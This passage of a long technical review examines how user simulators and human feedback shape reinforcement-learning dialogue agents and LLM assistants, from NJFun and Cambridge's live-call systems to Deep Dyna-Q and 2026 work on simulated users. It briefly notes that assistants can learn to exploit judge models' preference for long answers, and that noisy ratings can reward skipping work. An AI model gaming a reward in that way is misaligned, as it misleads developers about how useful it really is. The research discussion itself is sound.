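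This explanation fits the cross-simulator results, but nobody tested it directly. Shi and colleagues could have done so by adding the request to a learned simulator, retraining its agent and checking whether the gap closed. The single-network simulator was also worse at sticking to its goal, which limits what an agent can learn from it about finding the right restaurant. Volunteers rated it 3.18 on this measure and the other five simulators at least 4.58.

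### Realism and coverage

The missing request shows that a simulator can resemble its recordings and still leave out something the agent needs. Realism is how closely simulated users match real users in what they do and how often they do it. Coverage is how much of the behaviour the agent will meet in use appears in training often enough for the agent to learn from.

If 2 per cent of real users ask for another restaurant, a realistic simulator would make the request in about 80 of 4,000 training dialogues, spread over many different situations. An unrealistic simulator that asks in 30 per cent of dialogues would provide 1,200 examples. The realistic simulator is better for estimating how often the finished agent will succeed, but the unrealistic one may be better for training it.

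Shi and colleagues also had ten volunteers read simulated dialogues and rate the users, which gives a rough measure of realism. The simulator with learned acts and templates got the best overall rating, 4.74, but the agent trained on it ranked fifth of six with people. The agenda-based simulator with recorded sentences got 3.74 and produced the best agent. The rank correlation between this rating and the agents' success with people is −0.09 across the six simulators. The volunteers judged only how the transcripts read, and someone who reads five dialogues can't notice that a simulated user hardly ever makes a particular request.

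Ai, Tetreault and Litman, in *Comparing User Simulation Models For Dialog Strategy Learning*, had tested the same idea on a physics tutor at the University of Pittsburgh. To make students more certain of their answers, the tutor had to choose between strong feedback, which states clearly whether an answer is right, and weak feedback, which doesn't. The researchers built three simulated students from 130 recorded dialogues with 26 students.

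The realistic student gave right or wrong answers, certain or uncertain, as often as real students had after the same question and feedback. The restricted random student gave these four kinds of answer with equal probability. The fully random student ignored the question and repeated any answer from the recordings. The researchers trained policies on 40,000 dialogues with each simulated student, then tested them on the realistic one. They counted how many of 500 dialogues had more certainty than the median in the training dialogues, so the baseline was 250.

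| Simulated student in training | Dialogues above the old median |
|---|---|
| Realistic | 222 |
| Restricted random | 390 |
| Fully random | 192 |

The restricted random student produced the best policy even though the test used the realistic student. Ai and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the recordings, where 25.8 per cent of the possible dialogue states never occurred. The realistic student seldom led the tutor into these states, so the tutor learned little about them. The fully random student explored more widely, but less usefully, because it got 90 per cent of its answers wrong and the tutor spent much of its practice on long chains of corrections that rarely happen otherwise.

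The table shows the most favourable of four set-ups, which differed in their rewards and in what the tutor could observe. The restricted random student did best in all four by the number of dialogues above the median, but by average certainty it was clearly best only in this one. No students tried the new policies, so the experiment shows only that policies didn't need a realistic simulator in training to do well with one in testing. In her doctoral thesis, *User Simulation for Spoken Dialog System Development* (2009), Ai concluded that training a policy doesn't always need realistic simulated users. For testing a system, however, she found that simulated users based on the statistics of real behaviour gave results similar to people's. Schatzmann and Young had suggested a similar split between training and testing after their 2009 trial.

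### Practising with several simulators at once

If each simulator leaves out something different, an agent could practise with several. In *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained with four simulated users, three from Shi and colleagues (2019) and one based on GPT, a language model already trained on large amounts of general text. Two of the four were agenda-based, one using templates and the other recorded sentences, and the other two had learned their acts from data. They kept three more of the 2019 simulated users for testing.

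An agent trained with the simulators one after another adapted to each new one at the expense of the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. After training with the two agenda-based simulators, it succeeded 93.0 per cent of the time with the one that used recorded sentences. That rate fell to 59.5 per cent after further training with a learned simulator, and to 47.5 per cent after training with the GPT simulator.

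The agent therefore had to keep meeting all four. One version picked a partner at random for each dialogue. Another gave more practice with the users the agent found difficult, by assigning each simulated user the weight

1 ÷ (success rate + bonus − 0.75 × lowest success rate)

and dividing each weight by the total to get probabilities. The bonus is √(2 ln t ÷ n), where t counts training dialogues and n is the number of times the agent has met that user. A user it has seldom met has a large bonus. Suppose the success rates are 95, 90 and 60 per cent and the bonuses are too small to matter. The weights are then 1 ÷ 0.50, 1 ÷ 0.45 and 1 ÷ 0.15, so the difficult user gets 61 per cent of the practice. As written, the bonus lowers the weight of a seldom-met user, although Liu and colleagues intend it to keep every user in rotation.

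In training, the agenda-based user with recorded sentences was the most difficult and got 45.1 per cent of the practice. Averaged over all seven simulated users, the agent with adjusted practice succeeded 92.9 per cent of the time and the one with random partners 92.4 per cent. The agent that had practised only with the agenda-based user with recorded sentences reached 91.7 per cent, so adding more simulators improved little on training with the best single one.

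Training on several simulators helped even less when the best one was left out. Liu and colleagues also trained agents on the agenda with templates, the learned user with templates and the GPT user, leaving out the simulator that used recorded sentences. The agent with adjusted practice succeeded 55.5 per cent of the time with the omitted user, compared with 54.0 per cent for an agent trained only on the agenda with templates. Across all seven users, the agent with adjusted practice averaged 85.4 per cent, while the agent trained only on the omitted user averaged 91.7 per cent.

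More simulators can also introduce more mistakes. Tang, Kulkarni and Yang (2021) point out in *High-Quality Diversification for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* that a varied set of learned user simulators prepares an agent for rare requests, but that errors in the simulators' behaviour can spread to the agent's policy.

### The same agents with stricter judges

Liu and colleagues also tested their agents with people. Five volunteers each held ten dialogues with every agent, and a dialogue succeeded only if the agent identified the user's whole goal and supplied everything the user asked for. The table compares these results with the average over the seven simulated users.

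| Simulated users in training | Average in simulation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 81.4% | 76% |
| Agenda, recorded sentences | 91.7% | 84% |
| Learned, templates | 63.6% | 34% |
| GPT | 76.6% | 58% |
| Four users, random partner | 92.4% | 92% |
| Four users, adjusted practice | 92.9% | 92% |

Here, too, the average score over several simulators ranked the agents well, but the score on the training simulator did not. The agent trained on the learned user with templates scored 99.0 per cent with that user, the highest training score of the four agents trained on one simulator, but did worst with people. The advantage of training on four users is less certain than it looks, because 92 per cent against 84 per cent is 46 successful dialogues against 42, and the eight-point difference has a standard error of about six points.

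The agent with 34 per cent also suggests that results from different human tests may not be comparable. Its scores with the 2019 simulated users are identical to those Shi and colleagues had published for their agent, so it was probably the same agent, but their crowdworkers had given it 78.1 per cent. The crowdworkers could award half a point for a partial solution and decided for themselves what counted as solved. The volunteers worked from explicit criteria, and 30 of their 50 goals were somewhat complex.

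The two agents trained on a single agenda-based user scored only five to seven points lower in the stricter human test, so the stricter rules did not affect all agents equally. The agent trained on the learned user had averaged 30 per cent with the three agenda-based users, close to its result under strict rules. The agenda-based users may have applied the same criteria as the strict judges. If so, crowdworkers who accepted incomplete answers hid a real weakness that had shown up in simulation.

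In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested a wider range of systems with both an agenda-based simulator and people. The systems were assembled from different components for tasks such as booking hotels, trains and restaurants. The simulated scores correlated moderately with the human ones but greatly overestimated performance. The researchers still recommend simulation as a cheaper substitute for human evaluation early in development, when a developer mainly needs to discard poor designs.

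Their best system in simulation used a handwritten policy and succeeded 80.9 per cent of the time. Replacing only that policy with one trained by reinforcement learning lowered the success rate to 54.1 per cent. An agenda-based simulator might favour a handwritten policy, since the rules of both reflect developers' ideas of how a booking should go, so this comparison alone doesn't show which policy people would prefer.

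### Language models as simulated users

Later studies replaced the small networks of 2018 and 2019 with larger language models. *GenTUS* (2022) describes a learned simulator that produces both the user's acts and the sentences using a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. In *DuetSim* (2024), Luo, Tang and colleagues gave instructions to existing language models such as ChatGPT instead of training on recorded dialogues.

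DuetSim uses two models. The generator chooses the user's next act in steps, first the type of act, then the subject, the slot and the value. The verifier checks the act against a list of common mistakes, such as contradicting the conversation so far. If it finds one, it sends the generator the requirement that the act broke, and the generator produces a new act. Further steps turn the approved act into a sentence and make it more conversational.

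Both studies trained agents on their own simulator and on an agenda-based one, then tested each agent on both simulators. The table lists their success rates alongside those of Kreyssig and colleagues.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on agenda-based simulator | Tested on new simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreyssig and colleagues | Agenda-based | 99.5% | 45.5% |
| Kreyssig and colleagues | New | 94.0% | 96.6% |
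| *GenTUS* | Agenda-based, templates | 78% | 50% |
| *GenTUS* | New | 68% | 53% |
| Luo and colleagues | Agenda-based | 88% | 41% |
| Luo and colleagues | New | 83% | 46% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that training on DuetSim greatly improves an agent's ability to generalise, because the DuetSim-trained agent scored 83 per cent on the agenda-based simulator while the agenda-trained agent scored 41 per cent on DuetSim. But those scores come from different tests, and DuetSim was harder for both agents. On each simulator, the agent trained on it scored five points higher than the other agent. Each score is based on 100 dialogues and has a standard error of three to five points, so neither lead is reliable.

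The results for GenTUS are more reliable because each figure is based on 2,000 dialogues. The agenda-trained agent's success fell by 28 points when it moved to GenTUS, mostly because the new simulator was harder rather than because of overfitting. The agent trained on GenTUS scored only three points higher there, and it scored ten points lower on the agenda-based simulator. *ConvLab-3* (2022), which describes a toolkit for building dialogue systems, reports a result closer to that of 2018. Across three simulators, the agenda-trained policy did well only on the agenda-based one. The policy trained on GenTUS did best on both learned simulators and was only slightly worse on the agenda-based one.

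Errors by the simulated user can also lower an agent's success rate. In one of DuetSim's test goals, the user wants the phone number of a restaurant called the Ugly Duckling and has to ask what food it serves. Without the verifier, the simulated user asked about the food without naming the restaurant, and the system answered about a different one. In a separate test of the simulators, dialogues with the agenda-based user succeeded 97 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for DuetSim and 67 per cent for DuetSim without its verifier. An agent trained with a simulated user that makes these errors loses reward for conversations it could not have completed.

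Luo and colleagues think training with DuetSim is harder but more useful because its language is more varied. In their experiments, however, the simulators passed dialogue acts to the agent, so any benefit had to come from a greater variety of acts, not of sentences. Twenty annotators rated the ChatGPT version of DuetSim more natural than the agenda-based user with templates (1.60 against 1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2). They read conversations between the simulated users and a rule-based system, and nobody talked to the agents trained with DuetSim.

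## Learning from people instead of a simulator

An agent trained on conversations with people can't overfit to a simulator, but it usually has to learn from hundreds of conversations instead of tens of thousands. One early system could learn from so few because its designers left it very little to learn.

### A telephone service with 42 choices

NJFun was an experimental telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey, such as visiting a museum or a winery. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002), in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on 311 calls. The service needed to know the caller's preferred activity, town and time of day. The researchers fixed the obvious steps by hand and reduced the dialogue to 62 possible states. In 42 of these, the system could choose between two sensible actions. The choice was either between an open question ("How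 may I help you?") and a narrow one, or between confirming what the speech recogniser had heard and moving on.

Fifty-four AT&T employees from outside the project made the training calls, and the system chose at random whenever it had a choice. The researchers used counts from these calls to estimate how likely each outcome was. If the system had confirmed a town 40 times in some state and the caller had said yes 30 times, the estimated chance of a yes there was 0.75. A call earned 1 if the system searched its database for exactly the three details on the caller's task sheet, and −1 otherwise. The researchers then used the estimates and rewards to calculate the better action in each state. With two possible actions in each of 42 states, there were 2⁴² possible policies, more than four trillion, but each call provided data on every choice made during it, and only eight states came up fewer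 than ten times.

The learned policy began with the open question, asked a narrower one if it had to ask again, and mostly confirmed details when speech recognition confidence was low. Another 21 employees then made 124 calls. They completed 64 per cent of their tasks, compared with 52 per cent in training, a gap that chance would produce about 6 per cent of the time. Their ratings of the service didn't improve. Completion rose from 46 to 69 per cent on the last four of each caller's six tasks but fell from 66 to 55 per cent on the first two, though that drop could be due to chance. Singh and colleagues suspect that the policy suited experienced callers, who had supplied most of the training data.

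The learned policy's average reward was 0.27 in the real test, well below the 0.53 estimated from counts in the training calls. Choosing the best of many noisy estimates favours those that are too high, a problem Q-learning also has with a large vocabulary. The researchers also estimated the rewards of some standard handwritten policies, using the few training calls that happened to follow each one. The policy of asking open questions and always confirming scored 0.27 on 11 calls, the same as the learned policy. Learning clearly did better than random choice, but it may not have done better than the best handwritten policy.

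### A policy trained on live calls

Researchers at Cambridge wanted to train a policy from scratch on live calls, without narrowing the choices so much by hand, but their usual algorithms needed about 100,000 dialogues. In *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011) instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates how much reward an action will bring and how uncertain that estimate is. The method treats a result in one state as evidence about similar states.

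The uncertainty also controlled which actions the agent tried. For each action, the agent drew a random value from a bell curve around the estimate, then took the action with the highest draw. Suppose one action has an estimate of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has an estimate of 6. The agent tries the second action about one time in ten if its standard deviation is 3, but only about one time in 400 if it is 1. Callers therefore rarely encounter actions that have low estimates with little uncertainty.

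The researchers paid people to phone the system with set tasks, such as finding a pub that allows children and has a television. At the end of each call, callers pressed 1 if they thought they had succeeded and 0 if not. After 680 calls, the system's success rate did not differ significantly from that of a policy trained on the group's simulator, which had taken several person-years to build. The whole trial collected 2,960 calls in 24 days, so 680 calls would take less than six days at the average rate.

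Two years later the group repeated the experiment with a system whose state had 129 features instead of four. In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013), they compared three policies in separate tests with paid callers.

| Training | Test calls | Success | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 dialogues with people | 410 | 96.8% | 13.4 |
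| 10,000 simulated dialogues | 400 | 93.5% | 12.5 |
| 100,000 simulated dialogues | 397 | 91.2% | 11.6 |

The policy trained on people beat the better of the two trained in simulation by 3.3 points, with a standard error of 1.5. Ten times more training in simulation seemed to make the policy slightly worse, perhaps because it had overfitted to the simulator, but the drop is within the margin of error. The callers who trained the winning policy came from the same pool as those who tested it and had the same kinds of task, so its training closely matched the test. Customers with their own reasons for calling might behave differently.

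### Ratings that get worse as the agent gets better

The 2011 trial continued past 680 calls. The policy's success rate rose and fell in a cycle of about 1,500 calls. From around the 1,500th call, the callers' ratings also diverged from a check of whether the agent had supplied everything on the task sheet.

| Policy | Callers reported success | Task fully completed | Incomplete tasks rated as successes |
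|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 36.3% | 17.7% | 26% |
| Learning from live calls | 76.9% | 53.8% | 57% |
| Trained on the simulator | 85.7% | 63.7% | 68% |

Callers could easily tell when an erratic agent had gone wrong, but they were less likely to notice when a competent one left out a postcode. The reward for completing the task therefore shrinks as the agent improves. With the random policy, completing the task raised the chance of a good rating from 26 to 80 per cent, which is worth 10.8 points if a good rating earns 20. With the simulator-trained policy, it raised the chance from 68 to 94 per cent, worth only 5.2 points. Each turn costs one point, so a policy trained on such ratings would lose reward by spending six more turns to complete the task.

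In simulation, Gašić and colleagues found that giving the agent a wrong reward 30 per cent of the time did much more damage than garbling up to half of what the user said. In 2013 they therefore trained only on the 1,081 of 1,274 calls where the caller's rating agreed with the task check.

The check can also be wrong. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a caller whose task is to get the phone number and address of an expensive English restaurant. The caller gets the number but forgets to ask for the address, so the check records a failure although the agent did everything the caller asked. Outside experiments, callers have no task sheet, so the developer can't run the check.

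One answer was to learn to recognize success from simulated users, whose goals are known. *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) trained a network to predict from a dialogue alone whether it had succeeded, then used the predictions as the reward in 500 calls with paid users. Simulated users ask for everything on their list, so the network learns to judge whether the agent supplied what the user requested. The policy was at least as good as one trained with the agreement filter, which needed about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones. But the reward still depends on a simulator, because the network learns from simulated dialogues.

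### Asking for a rating only when in doubt

The 2016 system kept the reward formula of 20 points for success minus one per turn, but learned from callers' ratings whether a call counted as a success. A network compressed each call into 64 numbers, and a Gaussian process estimated the probability of success by comparing the call with those that callers had already rated.

If the estimate was between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asked the caller for a rating and learned from it. Otherwise it used its own prediction as the reward. It asked every caller at the start of training, then narrowed the range over the first 50 calls. The model also allowed for errors in the ratings, so that one careless rating didn't determine the reward for every similar call.

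Each policy needed about 150 ratings over 850 calls. Between the 500th and the 850th call, callers reported success 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 87.1 per cent for a policy that trusted every caller's rating. A policy can therefore learn more from fewer ratings if it discounts the unreliable ones. The evidence is somewhat circular, though, because the researchers measured the improvement with the same ratings they distrusted.

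Across three training runs, the system relied on its own prediction in 2,096 calls and agreed with the caller about 95 per cent of the time. Callers reported only 204 failures, so a system that always predicted success would have agreed with them 90 per cent of the time. The system recognised about half of the failures and rewarded the rest as successes. Some of these disagreements may be callers' mistakes, but the system was weakest at recognising failures, and a policy that already does well needs its failures recognised to improve.

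Su and colleagues describe the policy and the reward as learned from scratch. However, the network that compressed the calls had already trained on 8,565 earlier dialogues with paid users. That training didn't require ratings, but a developer launching a new service wouldn't have those dialogues.

### Deep Dyna-Q: practising against a model of the user

A third approach gets more training from each real conversation by using it to build a simulator. *Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018) did this for the film-ticket task, citing KB-InfoBot's poor results with people as a reason not to rely on a fixed simulator. It adapted Dyna-Q, a method Richard Sutton published in 1990, to neural networks.

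The agent starts with a policy and a "world model", both trained on recorded conversations between people. The world model is a network that takes the state of the dialogue and the agent's last act, and predicts the user's next act, the reward and whether the dialogue is over. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The agent talks to a real user, stores every turn and improves its policy by Q-learning.
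2. The world model trains on the stored turns, so that its predictions move closer to what real users did.
3. The agent holds K dialogues with the world model and updates its policy by Q-learning on those too.

The agent earned 80 points for success and lost 40 for failure and 1 for each turn. Before training, the researchers gave it 100 dialogues held by a simple rule-based agent, so it had some successes to learn from.

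They ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the handwritten film simulator by Xiujun Li and colleagues played the "real" user. In the second, people from Microsoft Research talked to the agents throughout training and said at the end of each conversation whether it had succeeded. The table gives success rates by the number of training dialogues with the "real" user.

| Practice dialogues (K) | Simulator as "real" user: 100 | 200 | 300 | People: 100 | 150 | 200 |
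|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6% | 53.1% | 64.8% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 45.5% |
| 5 | 60.6% | 71.3% | 73.7% | 46.2% | 56.4% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 66.2% | 76.6% | 78.4% | 55.6% | 64.2% | 73.3% |

More practice helped in both versions. With people, the agent without practice was still useless after 100 dialogues. It asked one person which theatre they would like, ignored the reply "Which theater is available?" and kept asking until the person gave up. The results with people are less reliable than the simulated ones because they come from two training runs per agent. The researchers also describe runs of 150 dialogues but report results at 200, without explaining the difference.

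In the simulated version, an agent with no world model but five times as many "real" dialogues reached 65.6 per cent at the first checkpoint, almost the same as the agent with ten practice dialogues for each real one. Ten practice dialogues therefore helped about as much as four extra real ones at that stage. With people, they would probably replace fewer real dialogues, since a network can copy a handwritten simulator more easily than a person.

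### How bad practice teaches bad habits

The practice helped much less when the researchers froze the world model after its initial training. With ten practice dialogues, this agent reached 64.1 per cent after 300 dialogues, no better than with no practice.

Suppose that checking the date before booking earns 40 points on average, and that booking without checking earns 20 because users often reject the ticket. The world model was trained on few rejections, so booking without checking earns 50 in the practice dialogues it generates. If the agent learns from ten practice dialogues for each real one, its estimate for not checking settles near (10 × 50 + 20) ÷ 11 = 47, and it stops checking. With one practice dialogue per real one, the estimate is 35, and it keeps checking. Collecting more real dialogues at the same ratio doesn't help unless they also correct the world model.

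Early in training, the agent knows so little that even crude practice helps. Later, the world model's errors do more harm than the extra practice does good, so Peng and colleagues used a rule of thumb to reduce K late in training.

*Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2018) replaces the rule of thumb with a filter. (This is Shang-Yu Su, whereas Pei-Hao Su led the 2016 study of ratings.) The system, D3Q, adds a second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that a dialogue involved a real user. The agent practises only on simulated dialogues that score between 0.45 and 0.55, which the discriminator can't clearly classify as real or simulated. The discriminator and the world model both keep training as real dialogues come in.

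D3Q's training experiments all used the handwritten simulator as the "real" user. These are some of the success rates, each measured on 150 test dialogues, with a standard error of about four points.

| Agent | Practice rounds | 100 epochs | 200 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 0 | 44.7% | 70.0% | 78.7% |
| Deep Dyna-Q | 4 | 54.7% | 71.3% | 80.7% |
| D3Q | 4 | 74.7% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
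| Deep Dyna-Q | 9 | 57.3% | 55.3% | 48.0% |
| D3Q | 9 | 63.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| D3Q, discriminator not trained | 9 | 71.3% | 84.0% | 74.0% |

Without the rule of thumb, Deep Dyna-Q with nine practice rounds got worse as training went on, while D3Q held up. But a version of D3Q whose discriminator never learned anything did better than D3Q at all three points, so the table gives little reason to think that training the discriminator helped. By 300 epochs, the agent with no practice had also overtaken both D3Q agents.

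People tested D3Q but didn't train it. They talked to agents that had trained on the simulator for 100 epochs and succeeded significantly more often with D3Q than with the other two agents. D3Q's lead in simulation was also largest at that point.

The filter can remove practice on things users don't do, but even with better training it couldn't supply practice on things the world model leaves out. A perfect discriminator's score for a dialogue equals its frequency among real users divided by the sum of its frequencies among real and simulated ones. A kind of dialogue that is nine times as common with real users as with the world model would score 0.9, and D3Q would discard the few simulated examples of it.

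### Days of calls or years of programming

Later work tried to make better use of a limited number of real conversations. In *Switch-based Active Deep Dyna-Q*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a component that decides at each step whether to learn from real or simulated experience, and steered the simulated dialogues towards situations the agent had barely explored. In *Budgeted Policy Learning for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) fixed the number of real conversations in advance and scheduled how many to use at each stage of training. Both papers report better results than Deep Dyna-Q in tests with simulated and real users.

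A model that predicts the user's replies can also help without generating practice dialogues. In *Learning Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy with Opposite Agent Awareness* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2020), the agent predicted the user's reply to a possible action and considered that prediction before acting. The policy still learned only from the actual user's replies, so it could learn to ignore a poor prediction. On MultiWOZ booking tasks this agent succeeded 81.6 per cent of the time, compared with 62.7 per cent for Deep Dyna-Q and 51.7 per cent for plain Q-learning. The user in all of these tests was an agenda-based simulator, and people tried only the version of the agent that negotiated over books, hats and balls.

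For a narrow telephone service, the Cambridge results favour live training. A thousand real calls produced a better policy than 100,000 simulated ones, and training took days, whereas the simulator took years to write. This comparison leaves out the burden on callers, who at first talked to an agent that acted at random. Paid callers put up with that, but customers might hang up, and training would have to start again for each new service. The Cambridge agents also chose among only 11 to 20 abstract actions. An agent that learns which words to use can make many more mistakes, and a simulator or practice with a world model is most useful while the agent is making its worst ones.

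Companies that run chatbots now have plenty of real conversations, but few come with a usable reward. *WildReward* (2026) reports that in a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages to chatbots, about 82 per cent expressed no opinion of the previous answer and 17 per cent were negative. Some of the complaints were unjustified, for example when a user objected to a correct refusal. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes models trained on users' own comments and their earlier conversations, and reports clear gains over strong baselines. The method has so far used a fixed set of recorded conversations, and the paper proposes next to have a deployed model keep learning from its current users. The Cambridge agent learned this way, and its callers' ratings became less reliable as it improved.

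## Assistants trained against language models that play the user

Developers training an assistant on whole conversations usually pair it with a second language model instructed to behave like a user. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this training makes an assistant more useful to people. An assistant trained with a role-playing model earned much higher rewards than the original assistant, but people liked it no better.

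### One assistant, four simulated users

In their main experiment, the Berkeley researchers started each training run from the same assistant, a 3-billion-parameter language model, and changed only the simulated user. All four simulated users ran on a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family.

Each simulated user has a short goal, such as getting a text rewritten more concisely. Another language model wrote these goals by summarising real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and ChatGPT. The assistant never sees the goal and has to work it out from the messages. A conversation ends when the simulated user signals that it is finished, or after five exchanges, which is enough for 91 per cent of WildChat conversations.

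The simplest simulated user role-plays the whole conversation. Its instructions are to stay in character, make vague or incomplete demands at first and make occasional mistakes. A variant opens with a message that a real WildChat user typed and role-plays only the later turns. Another adds a persona drawn at random for each conversation. Personas include an impatient user, a careless typist and a user who asks side questions that the assistant can't answer.

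The researchers fine-tuned the fourth simulated user, training it further on the users' side of 268,636 WildChat conversations, so it learned to predict what a real user typed next and when that user left. It also opens with a real message.

Two other language models judge the conversation, in place of a reward formula. Each reads the conversation and the hidden goal, then gives a whole number from 0 to 10 using a written rubric that covers whether the assistant addressed the request, gave enough useful information and was clear. The reward is the average of the two scores. The developers still decide what makes a good conversation, but they describe it in sentences instead of setting reward weights. Suh and colleagues warn that judge models have biases, such as a preference for long answers, which an assistant can learn to exploit.

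The training algorithm, GRPO, is a policy gradient method that uses the average score of a group of attempts as its baseline. The assistant holds five conversations from the same starting point. If they score 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9.5, the average is 7.5, so training makes the last two more likely and the others less likely. In the persona variant, all five conversations have the same persona, because otherwise the assistant could score lower just because it got the impatient user. The researchers also applied a small KL penalty. Each run took about 100,000 simulated conversations and three days on eight processors.

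### What 283 people preferred

Training with the simulated user that role-plays throughout raised the assistant's average score from 68.5 to 88.5 (on the judges' scale, multiplied by ten). Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people online to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two assistants. The assistants' answers to each message appeared side by side in random positions. The participant picked one and explained why, and the conversation continued from that answer for at least five turns.

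| Comparison | Choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5 to 54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3 to 61.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4 to 61.1 |

The first interval includes gains of up to five points, but the developers had expected much more because the reward rose by 20 points. Training against the fine-tuned user produced a clear but modest improvement, since people still chose the untrained assistant's answer about four times in ten.

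Participants often described answers from the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user as personal and aware of context, but some found them too long or too literary. They praised the assistant trained with the role-played user for complete, tidy drafts but often called it stiff and heavy on bullet points. People who preferred the untrained assistant liked its brevity.

Each assistant in the comparison came from a single training run, so the intervals cover variation among conversations but not among runs. The researchers did repeat the experiment with a smaller starting assistant of 1.5 billion parameters, and automatic tests gave the same ranking.

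### Real openings, personas and larger models

The human study compared the fine-tuned user only with the weakest role-played one, and those two differ in their opening messages and their later replies. The automatic tests included all four. In WildBench, a benchmark built from 1,024 WildChat conversations that the researchers kept out of training, an assistant writes the next reply in a recorded conversation. Judge models then check the reply against a list of about 11 questions written for that conversation. Here, three models that had played no part in the training judged the replies by majority vote.

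| Practice partner | Checklist items met | Win rate against untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Role-played throughout | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Real opening, then role-played | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Real opening, role-played with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Real opening, then fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| No simulated user, recorded conversations | 61.0% | 67.9% |

The gap between the weakest simulated user (plain role-play) and the strongest (fine-tuned) is 7.9 points. Replacing the invented opening message with a real one closes 3.0 points of the gap, and personas close another 1.1. The remaining 3.8 points come from how the fine-tuned user behaves after its opening. Copying first messages from a log could therefore provide more than a third of the advantage of fine-tuning, and the opening messages may also explain part of the preference that people showed.

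The fine-tuned user helped most with creative writing, where the assistant trained with it scored 12.9 points higher on the checklist than the one trained with plain role-play. The two assistants did not differ significantly on mathematics and coding. Those questions tend to have a right answer, and practice in conversation doesn't teach a model to find it. The human study covered only writing, where the choice of simulated user matters most, so the gap might be smaller across everything that people ask an assistant to do.

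Larger models made better simulated users only when they had learned from real users. When the researchers ran the persona variant on newer models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the trained assistants met 57.5 and 59.2 per cent of the checklist, compared with 57.7 before, and neither change brought a significant gain. With fine-tuned users of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the assistants met 60.7, 61.5 and 64.8 per cent. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without sounding more like real users, whereas a larger fine-tuned model imitates them more closely.

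The assistant in the last row of the table was trained without a simulated user. It wrote a single reply at each point in a recorded conversation, and the judges scored that reply. It did as well on WildBench as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user, but WildBench suits this method because it also tests single replies to recorded conversations. When both assistants held whole conversations with simulated users, the one trained with the fine-tuned user scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. Human raters did not compare the two. The experiments therefore give good evidence for choosing a realistic simulated user over a role-played one, but weaker evidence for using any simulated user when a developer already has several hundred thousand real conversations.

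### Each assistant with the other simulated users

Suh and colleagues also ran a cross-simulator test, as Kreyssig and colleagues did in 2018 and Shi and colleagues did in 2019. They added a fifth simulated user that no assistant had trained with, fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations with newer versions of ChatGPT. These are average judge scores out of 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-play throughout | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned user |
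|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played throughout | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-played with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on later data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The two assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7 when tested with the user that role-plays throughout, but they were 9.6 points apart when tested with the fine-tuned user. A developer who ran only the first test would wrongly conclude that the choice of training partner made no difference. The gap also depends on the length of the conversation. In tests with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained with a real opening and role-play lost points faster in later turns than the one trained with the fine-tuned user.

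The test ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, which supports the researchers' suggestion that developers can use it in place of a human study for a quick check. But it exaggerated the progress. The assistant trained with plain role-play scored 12 points higher than the untrained one even with the unfamiliar fine-tuned user, yet people saw no improvement. The scores came from the same rubric and judge models as the training reward, so some of the 12 points may reflect features those models score highly, such as complete and tidy drafts. Changing the simulated user cannot reveal that kind of exploit, because the judge models stay the same.

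Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to the simulated user. Role-playing models write cooperative, well-organised messages and react to a given answer in much the same way each time, so the assistant is trained on a narrow range of conversations. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get annoyed. Role-playing models also almost never end a conversation, though real users often do. This explanation fits the finding that personas, which add some variety, helped a little. But the researchers never varied predictability on its own, and the fine-tuned user also differs from the others in vocabulary, length and typing errors.

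The fine-tuned user learned from people's reactions to ChatGPT, but as training changes the assistant, the conversations become less like the recorded ones. Peng and colleagues had already encountered this problem with the frozen world model in Deep Dyna-Q. Suh and colleagues propose either starting each simulation in the middle of a real conversation and running it for only a few turns, or periodically collecting new conversations with people and retraining the simulated user on them.

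### 451 people in place of the simulated customer

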